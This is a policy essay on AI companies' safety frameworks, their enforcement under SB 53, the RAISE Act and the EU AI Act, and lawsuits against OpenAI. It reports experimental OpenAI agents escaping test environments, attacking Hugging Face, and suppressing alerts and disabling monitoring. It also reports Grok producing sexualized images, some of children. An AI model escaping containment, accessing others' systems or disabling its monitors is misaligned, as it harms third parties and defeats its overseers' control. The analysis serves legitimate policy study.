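Anthropic's voluntary policy mainly covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and models that pursue their own aims. OpenAI's framework tracks biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that can improve itself. The list in xAI (2026) is somewhat wider. It follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and includes "harmful manipulation" as well as cyberattacks and loss of control. California's SB 53 requires frameworks to address catastrophic risk, which it defines by incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

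Many of the harms that people now blame on AI look different. The Future of Life Institute lists psychosis and self-harm among chatbot users, wrongful deaths, and damage to education and the environment. Some of the deaths have led to lawsuits. The institute concedes that its grades for current harms probably understate the problem, because they rely on benchmarks and documented incidents.

A safety framework can cover only some harms without drawing attention away from the rest, just as a fire code doesn't make burglary more common. Developers also have usage policies and content rules for everyday harms. A narrow framework becomes a problem if people take it as proof that a developer's systems are safe in every way, or if the developer stops funding protections against other harms.

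### Grok's sexualized images

In May 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) mainly covered xAI's failure to finish its safety framework on time. It also mentioned a report that xAI's chatbot Grok would remove the clothes from photos of women on request. The framework published that August covered "malicious use and loss of control," and xAI (2025) kept those two categories in a new version dated December 31.

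That same day, Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users were already asking Grok's public account on X, xAI's social network, to undress people in photos, and the requests now multiplied. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million showed women in a sexualized way.

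The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 65% as sexualized. It found 101 sexualized images of children, about one in 200, and from these estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few cases, that estimate could be off by about a fifth in either direction by chance. The center counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualized, so the figure isn't a count of illegal images.

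This was obviously wrong, even without a catastrophic-risk framework. "Malicious use" could include undressing a stranger in a photo, but the numerical limits xAI had published in August concerned dishonesty and dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, so Grok could have met both limits and still produced all of these images.

X had made promises that did cover the harm. In January it said it would "continue to have zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity. It had also assessed the danger in reports that EU law requires. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, read three years of these reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item." Because X had assured regulators about this harm, the episode looks more like false assurance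 than deflection.

The companies' replies didn't rely on the framework either. X first blamed users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as other offenders, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In mid-January, X restricted the images Grok's account would generate and said it remained "committed to making X a safe platform for everyone." The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI presents its model cards, safety evaluations and framework as signs of its commitment to safety, but neither reply used them as a defense.

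There is also little sign that regulators were distracted. By January 22, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December. A defender of the deflection claim could reply that the problem had been public since May 2025 and that regulators acted only after millions of images had been generated. But xAI had no finished framework for much of that period, so it is hard to blame the framework for the delay.

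### Military use

The companies had once published commitments that covered military work. OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and Meta also reversed earlier bans between 2024 and 2026, and that all four companies now seek defense partnerships.

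Governments wanted the technology and were willing to pay for it, so the companies had a strong reason to change their policies whether or not they had safety frameworks. The companies were expanding those frameworks during the same years, but that doesn't by itself show that they traded one promise for another. SB 53 doesn't make up for the policy changes, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

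Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Amodei later cited those limits when asked about the company's possible role in a strike on a school in Minab. The strike, during the US military campaign against Iran, reportedly killed around 120 children, and reports linked Anthropic's model to it. Amodei conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. He also said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines," because a human had made the final decision.

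This is the clearest case here of a company citing a commitment when asked about a harm the commitment didn't cover. The answer may be accurate, but a rule that a person must approve each strike doesn't prevent a model from suggesting the wrong building. Khlaaf makes a similar objection to red lines.

The red lines didn't satisfy the institute's reviewers, who criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements." The institute recommended stronger safeguards for military use. The index began grading military use only in 2026, so these experts, at least, scrutinized the subject more after the companies changed their policies.

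### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about AI destroying humanity make people care less about the harm it does now. They ran three online experiments in 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

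Participants saw either five news headlines with short introductions or none. One group read about existential threats, another about present dangers, and another about the benefits of AI. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated statements about how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

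As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table gives their effect on ratings of immediate harms, where a negative number would support the distraction claim.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First test | Repeat, in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
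| Capability of causing them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Seriousness if they happen | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The only result that supports distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Only the rise of 0.18, which is in the opposite direction, clearly survived the same adjustment. In the third experiment, participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

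This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't push present harms out of people's minds. It is weaker evidence about years of news coverage, and weaker still about company pledges, because pledges are supposed to reassure people, whereas stories about extinction frighten them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people think about AI, accepts the result for individuals but notes that it doesn't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

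No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether AI companies' safety pledges draw attention away from harm. A fair test would need at least three groups. One would read that a developer had promised to withhold any model that helps people make biological weapons, another would read unrelated news about the company, and a third would read a promise to stop its model from making sexual images of real people. Everyone would then say how worried they were about such images and whether the law should do more about them. If the weapons pledge lowered concern about the images compared with the unrelated news, that would be deflection. If only the image pledge did, people would be responding to a promise about the problem itself.

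The closest experiment on AI supports only the weaker effect. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans messages about AI's environmental impact. Positive messages made people more optimistic about that impact and less supportive of regulation. So good news about AI can reassure people, though these messages were about the environment and weren't promises by companies.

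Many Americans already seem suspicious of AI companies, so a safety pledge may not easily reassure them. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June 2026 and asked why AI companies propose regulations. About 43% thought the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 15% thought they were meant to benefit the companies and the public equally, and 9% thought their main purpose was to protect the public. The other third weren't sure.

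### Pressure for legislation

The strongest experimental evidence on whether voluntary rules hold back laws comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand regulation.

The researchers first asked people how strongly they supported strict measures, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks. They then described a voluntary program by the companies and asked again. In some versions the companies promised containers with 70% recycled content, and in others only 30%. The versions also varied in whether every company in the industry took part or only half did.

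In simulations summarized by Malhotra (2019), the side that wanted regulation won in 68% of cases when there was no voluntary program, 16% when every company joined a weak program, and 4% when every company joined a demanding one. A program that only half the companies joined made little difference, even if it was demanding. Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective."

If people react to AI pledges in the same way, how many developers sign matters more than what they promise. The Seoul commitments would then have held back less legislation than critics fear, because some leading developers never signed. Critics would worry more about a standards authority that every major developer joined, especially if it required little of its members.

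The experiment still doesn't show that commitments draw attention away from other harms. The pledge and the proposed law both concerned plastic packaging, so people were deciding whether the same problem still needed government action. A critic of AI frameworks has to show that a promise about biological weapons weakens support for a law about something else, such as chatbots that give teenagers dangerous advice. The officials were also answering a survey, whereas a legislator deciding how to vote hears from lobbyists, party leaders and angry constituents, and a scandal like Grok's can change the politics within days.

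A pledge can also have the opposite effect. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies of companies that voluntarily adopted contested practices, such as selling cage-free eggs. Announcing the change could increase public support for a law requiring the practice, although the effect depended on people's politics. A company that changes its behavior may convince people that a problem exists and merits legislation.

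In Senate testimony, Harris (2024) called the White House AI commitments "positive steps. But not enough," and cited the many voluntary agreements as evidence that self-regulation wouldn't work. Harris added that most chief executives of the largest AI companies were calling for government regulation. Legislators later passed laws that require frameworks, so the pledges didn't prevent legislation on the subjects they covered.

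Safety commitments may have influenced which subjects legislators chose. In AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, Sarah Myers West argues that OpenAI's calls for regulation always come with a qualifier, such as a limit to artificial general intelligence or to models above some threshold. Such limits leave out the products already on sale, and Myers West thinks companies support these rules to head off bolder ones. California's SB 53 focuses on catastrophes, which fits this account, but the state's legislators may have wanted such a law anyway. The EU also banned undressing tools, even though the leading frameworks hardly mention that harm.

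Legislators have public support for going further. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, also found that people on average preferred government to private authority, though Brazilians slightly favored self-regulation by technology firms and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

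In the AI Policy Institute poll, support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the pollsters offered AI standards as an alternative, which resembles Malhotra and colleagues' finding. People seem to support a drastic measure less when a milder one is available. The claim about legislation is therefore better supported than the other two, although the evidence concerns milder remedies for the same problem, not neglect of a different one.

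### Spending inside companies

In *Beware safety-washing*, Vaintrob argues that a company has less reason to reduce harm once it has earned a label for safety. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because developers don't publish how much staff and money they devote to each kind of harm. A useful test would compare those figures before and after a company adopted its framework.

xAI's staffing looks like evidence at first. Vergnolle cites reported internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. But the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team for extreme risks either. The company seems to have spent little on any kind of safety, which is a serious criticism but a different one.

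The institute's grades allow a rough comparison across companies. If frameworks drew resources away from current harms, companies with good frameworks should tend to do worse on those harms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the three best grades for both frameworks and current harms. Meta and xAI did better on frameworks than on current harms, as the critics would predict, while Z.ai and Alibaba had no frameworks and did better on current harms. Overall, the grades don't support the critics, but richer companies may simply do more in both areas.

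Companies also have commercial reasons to care about harms that make the news. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that recent corporate communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage a brand. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms, but argues that critics have to show this rather than infer it from the executives' talk of extinction.

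The best evidence that commitments shift resources is still Karnofsky's worry that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights drew effort from duller security work. He saw the work being done, and his explanation, that people put their effort into the goal outsiders will check, is believable. But both kinds of work were security, and he wasn't describing money that would otherwise have gone to protecting users from a chatbot.

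## What courts and regulators have done with safety promises

Outsiders can seldom see how a developer spends its safety budget, but a state attorney general can subpoena its records. Some recent statutes require developers to keep the promises in their safety frameworks. Much older laws against deceiving the public cover almost anything a company says about its products, whether or not it has a framework. So far, governments have relied mainly on the older laws, mostly against OpenAI. By early December 2026, no state suing OpenAI had won a judgment.

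### Laws that hold a developer to its own framework

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and take in more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover subjects including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and the risk that a model will get around the company's internal controls. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach" and as much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

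The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that doesn't publish the required documents, breaks its framework, or fails to report a critical safety incident. The same penalty applies to a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk or about how well the company follows its framework. A statement is material if it would matter to the people relying on it. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time.

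Whether a developer follows its safety framework used to be a matter of reputation, and in California it is now a legal question. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic had put its pause pledge in its California framework, it could probably still have dropped the pledge lawfully, because the law requires developers to explain changes but not to get the state's permission.

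The duty to report incidents is also narrow. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. KQED left out that a company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exclusion applies only to tests designed to bring out that behavior. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, so the state could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but it would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the catastrophic risk had risen.

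The legislature's version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes New York as having replicated the California law. The revised act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to publish a framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The changes removed a rule that would have applied equally to every large developer and left one that depends on what each developer writes in its framework.

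Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whether or not they have promised to. They can choose to sign a code of practice that sets out one way to comply, which includes writing a safety framework. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) said it intended to sign and asked the state to avoid duplicating the code. A company that signs the code and then ignores it doesn't automatically break the AI Act, but it loses its easiest way of proving compliance. The European Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, and it can fine a company for giving it misleading information.

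Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and impose fines. The table compares the maximum fines for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, roughly the figure The Wall Street Journal reported for OpenAI in late November.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of revenue | Time taken to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
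| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to 0.006% | About half an hour |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $1.5 billion | About 11 days |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns about $960 million a week. If delaying a release by a week to finish a safeguard cost it only 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose $9.6 million, more than nine times California's maximum fine for one violation. A developer that cared only about money would release the model without waiting. For the smallest company the law covers, the same fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, 100 times the share it would be for the $50 billion company.

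These figures somewhat understate the deterrent, because a court might find many violations in one episode, and a lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents that a company would rather keep private. But SB 53 hasn't yet had a public test in court. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it with GPT-5.3-Codex, and the attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

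### When a safety claim is false in law

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money, and even a literally true statement can meet the test.

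The law can therefore apply to a company's public claims about its own good conduct. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) concerned Nike's public replies to criticism of working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Nike argued that the replies were part of a public debate, which would have given them strong free-speech protection. California's supreme court held that they were commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own business to potential customers. The parties settled before any court decided whether the replies were false. An AI developer that defends its safety record would face the same problem in California.

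Vague praise is much safer for a company. Courts call it "puffery," meaning a boast so general that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a case about advertisements for slow-growing lawn grass, a federal appeals court dismissed the slogan "Less is More" as puffery but let a competitor sue over "50% Less Mowing" because that claim could be tested. "We take safety seriously" resembles the slogan, while "outside evaluators tested this model for two weeks" can be checked, like the mowing claim.

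Texas applied this reasoning to AI in 2024. Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarizes patient records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied breaking the law but agreed to explain how it calculated any such figures. The state would have found it harder to object to a claim of "industry-leading accuracy."

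A promise about the future is harder to challenge in court than a claim about the present, even when the promise contains a number. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Even if the company's records showed that the team received less than promised, that alone wouldn't prove deception. A court would want to know whether OpenAI meant to keep the promise when it made it, and whether it kept repeating the promise after it knew it wouldn't keep it. A claim such as "We monitor all our tests" doesn't raise these questions, because it is either true or false on the day the company publishes it.

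This gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove numbers and dates from its safety pages. SB 53 doesn't prevent that, because a framework can address the required subjects in general terms.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents. His office had been investigating since September. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about its testing and its safety.

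The table sets OpenAI's assurances, as the state describes them, beside the allegation that bears on each most directly.

| What OpenAI is said to have assured the public | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face |
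| Its test environments could keep models from breaking out and causing damage | It has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It monitored its models robustly | Agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections while training models and experimenting with them |

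The allegation about disabled monitoring appears later in the filing, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI had itself disclosed the problem in October.

The claim of constant oversight is the most useful to the state's case, because the state can use logs and staff schedules to check whether anyone was watching. The phrase "appropriate safeguards" is closer to puffery. OpenAI could also argue that removing safeguards for a test is appropriate, since a developer can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. A judge will give more weight to OpenAI's exact words and their dates than to the state's summary.

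IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. The state says it can't tell, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies." A company can ignore an internal policy without breaking the Unfair Competition Law, so this allegation mostly serves as evidence that OpenAI broke the law in another way. A company gets into trouble if it has told the public that it follows the policy, or if ignoring the policy made its conduct unfair or dangerous.

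Bonta's office stresses that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which suggests that the company understood the danger. But OpenAI gave those warnings in public, so it can say that it didn't hide the danger. The state can answer that people who heard general warnings about AI still wouldn't know that the company's own test environment leaks. That answer seems right to the extent that OpenAI noticed the leaks. If it missed them, it may have believed its assurances, but sincerity isn't a defense to a claim that its statements were likely to deceive.

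### The second claim and the remedies

The suit also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which under California law is a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that uncontrolled agents threaten anyone with a computer on the internet. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI Models*, reports the state's fears for power grids, hospitals and banks.

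California has used nuisance law against large companies before. In 2017 a state appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, and in 2019 they settled for $305 million. The state had to show what the companies knew and did, but not that they had broken a promise. A nuisance claim could likewise reach an AI developer that had said nothing about safety, which matters if lawsuits over broken promises lead companies to promise less.

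Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to return money it obtained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the misconduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, and 100 unnamed parties whom the state can identify later.

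If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. Courts can count more violations when a company has misled many people. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, counting each misleading communication as a separate violation at $1,250 each. Still, the proposed court order probably worries OpenAI more than the fines do, since it would let a judge supervise how the company tests its models.

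### Why the suit doesn't rest on SB 53

The filing makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one under the statute on abating public nuisances, and neither is under SB 53. The state could still bring SB 53 into the case indirectly, because a breach of almost any other law counts as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the Associated Press, IBTimes UK and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describe claims about misleading statements, dangerous testing and unauthorized access to other people's systems, and don't mention SB 53.

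The limits of SB 53 suggest several reasons to use older laws instead. The attack killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI could argue that its statements about the test weren't about catastrophic risk. It could also argue that its framework governs releases and large-scale internal use, and that an experiment is neither. The good-faith exception would protect assurances that OpenAI reasonably believed. And SB 53 provides only for fines when a company violates its framework, while the older laws let a judge order the company to fix its testing.

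The state also left out its false advertising law, although the California Attorney General used it alongside the Unfair Competition Law in an unrelated case, *People v. Hyundai*. False advertising claims concern statements a company makes to sell something. OpenAI made many of the disputed statements while describing its research, so the broader Unfair Competition Law fits them better.

In the first big case about an AI developer's failure to control its models, the attorney general who enforces SB 53 has relied on general laws that also apply to companies outside AI. This is awkward for people who hoped that SB 53 would make safety commitments enforceable.

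### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to target one company for a problem that all the leading developers have found. He said OpenAI had published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified the organizations affected, strengthened its safeguards, and set up a way to identify and disclose such incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" in August and promised more isolated test environments.

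Other developers, including Anthropic, have had similar incidents. That bears on whether the state is treating OpenAI fairly, but it is a weak legal defense, since other companies' violations would not excuse OpenAI's. OpenAI also may not remain the only target. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

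The improvements OpenAI lists came after the attack. They could persuade a judge that the company doesn't need a strict court order, but they don't show that its earlier assurances were true.

A better objection is that the suit may discourage candor. Several of the state's most damaging facts, including the 80 losses of control and the disabled monitoring, come from OpenAI's own reports. KQED asked how often models have escaped at companies that didn't disclose it, and nobody outside those companies knows. A company that reads the complaint might decide to write less down. The state would reply that OpenAI disclosed too little, and only after Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agents. A law requiring every developer to report every loss of control would remove most of the problem, because a company couldn't then protect itself by keeping quiet.

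### Suits over ChatGPT

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in a case about the product people use rather than the company's internal experiments. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of putting speed and profit ahead of safety and "falsely assuring users it was safe," while ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence and collected children's data without proper parental oversight. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten claims: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. It wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026), four times California's figure.

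The product liability claims could matter most in the long run. If a court treats ChatGPT as a product, Florida could win by proving that a design defect hurt people, and OpenAI's promises would hardly matter. The deception claims depend much more on what OpenAI told users. OpenAI could call a statement as vague as "ChatGPT is safe" puffery, though courts are less likely to accept that defense when a customer's health is at stake and the company knows of a specific danger.

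Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia, and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. They also object that it pretends to be compassionate. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. As in Florida, the states have yet to prove any of this in court.

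Nine states sued over present harms that the safety frameworks barely mention. Even if the frameworks deflected public attention from those harms, as critics charge, they didn't prevent the suits. The states could sue because consumer protection law doesn't require a legislature to have anticipated the harm.

### Actions beyond a single company

Other officials took an interest in the Hugging Face incident before California sued. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve its records. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a group of attorneys general suggested that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. A letter like this isn't a finding that a company broke the law, but a company that destroys documents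 after receiving one can get into serious trouble in court.

Four days before California's suit, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents at several developers, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. This suit does not single out OpenAI. Unlike the attorney general, however, private plaintiffs have had to show since 2004 that they themselves lost money or property because of the unfair practice. California's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time to counter the practice. The nonprofits therefore have a way to meet it, though the companies will surely contest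 it.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4. Both companies have disclosed break-ins by their agents, but the Commission hasn't found that either one broke the AI Act. Some lawyers think it can't find a violation, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test is no longer confined to the laboratory once the model attacks real websites, even though OpenAI didn't intend it to.

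European and Californian law share a weakness. Legislators wrote both mainly for released models, but the worst known incidents happened during testing.

### The White House accord and outside audits

An outside auditor might have noticed the trouble in OpenAI's test environment before Hugging Face did. California nearly required one. SB 1047 would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year, and an early version of SB 53 would have done the same from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes a former OpenAI employee who thinks SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Nathan Calvin of Encode told the site that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and helped prevent "these sort of loss-of-control incidents." Both are guesses, since SB 1047 never took effect. Fortune's *OpenAI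 asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state for more regulation in August.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On September 29, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The White House announced deadlines on December 3, according to Reuters. The companies have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, a month before the January 31, 2027 deadline for the minimum standards those auditors should check for.

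A company that misses one of these deadlines breaks no law, but it would take a bigger risk by falsely claiming to have met it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the national law against deceptive business practices, has punished companies for breaking voluntary privacy promises since the 1990s. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled the commission's charges that it had misled users by telling them that their messages would disappear. A company's claim to have hired an outside auditor is as easy to check as Snapchat's promise was, but a claim to have strong internal controls will be harder to check at least until the January standards define a strong control.

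## Whether a published commitment identifies a careful developer

A court can punish a company for a false promise, but usually after the harm has occurred. A bank or a government that wants to deal only with careful developers has to choose beforehand, and a signed commitment is often the easiest thing to check.

Economists call an act a signal if it tells outsiders about a quality they can't observe directly. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, explain why many signals of good corporate behavior fail. A signal separates good companies from bad ones only if sending it is too difficult or expensive for the bad ones. Adopting a code of conduct or joining a government's voluntary program usually takes little time or money, so both kinds do it. Officials often make the problem worse by advertising how easy it is to join. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told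 companies considering its waste reduction program, "The amount of time and money you invest is up to you!"

### A hundred developers

Suppose there are 200 developers, half of them careful, and outsiders can't tell which. Each can sign a pledge to test its models for dangerous abilities. Of the 100 careful developers, 95 sign, since they run the tests anyway. Of the 100 careless ones, 80 sign, because nobody will check. A developer that signs then has about a 54% chance of being careful, only slightly more than the 50% chance for any developer in the group.

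If a government barred everyone who hadn't signed, it would remove 10 careless developers and 2 or 3 careful ones, and leave 40 careless ones in business with its apparent approval. If inspectors started checking and only 20% of the careless developers still signed, the probability that a signer is careful would rise to 83%, and the same ban would remove 40 careless developers.

The table adds two cases in which the pledge doesn't cleanly separate careful developers from careless ones. In one, the inspections involve so much paperwork that many careful developers don't sign, just as careless ones don't. In the other, nobody checks, and careless developers want the pledge more than careful ones do because they have more to cover up.

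| Case | Careful ones that sign | Careless ones that sign | Chance that a signer is careful | Who a ban on non-signers removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 95% | 80% | 54% | 10 careless, 2 or 3 careful |
| Inspectors check | 95% | 20% | 83% | 40 careless, 2 or 3 careful |
| Inspectors check, with heavy paperwork | 60% | 20% | 75% | 40 careless, 20 careful |
| The careless want cover | 60% | 80% | 43% | 10 careless, 20 careful |

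In the last case, a signature is a bad sign, because a developer picked at random would be careful half the time.

Whether a careless developer signs depends on what it gains and what it risks. Suppose a signature brings in $10 million of business and the promised tests cost $30 million. If nobody checked, a careless developer would sign and skip the tests. If it had a one-in-four chance of exposure, and exposure cost it $60 million, its expected loss would be $15 million, which is more than the signature brings in, so it wouldn't sign.

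But suppose the government then makes the pledge a condition of contracts worth $100 million. The careless developer will sign, risk the $15 million, and still skip the tests, so the signature becomes less informative. To get the tests done, the government has to raise the expected penalty above $30 million. Signing would then reveal little about a company's character, but all the signers would run the tests, which is what the public needs. California's fine of up to $1 million per violation is far below that level.

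### The chemical industry's code

AI commitments are too recent to show whether signers behave better over many years. The chemical industry has a longer record. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

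Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't give an amount. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, much as AI developers do under their safety frameworks. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and it hadn't expelled anyone for failing to comply.

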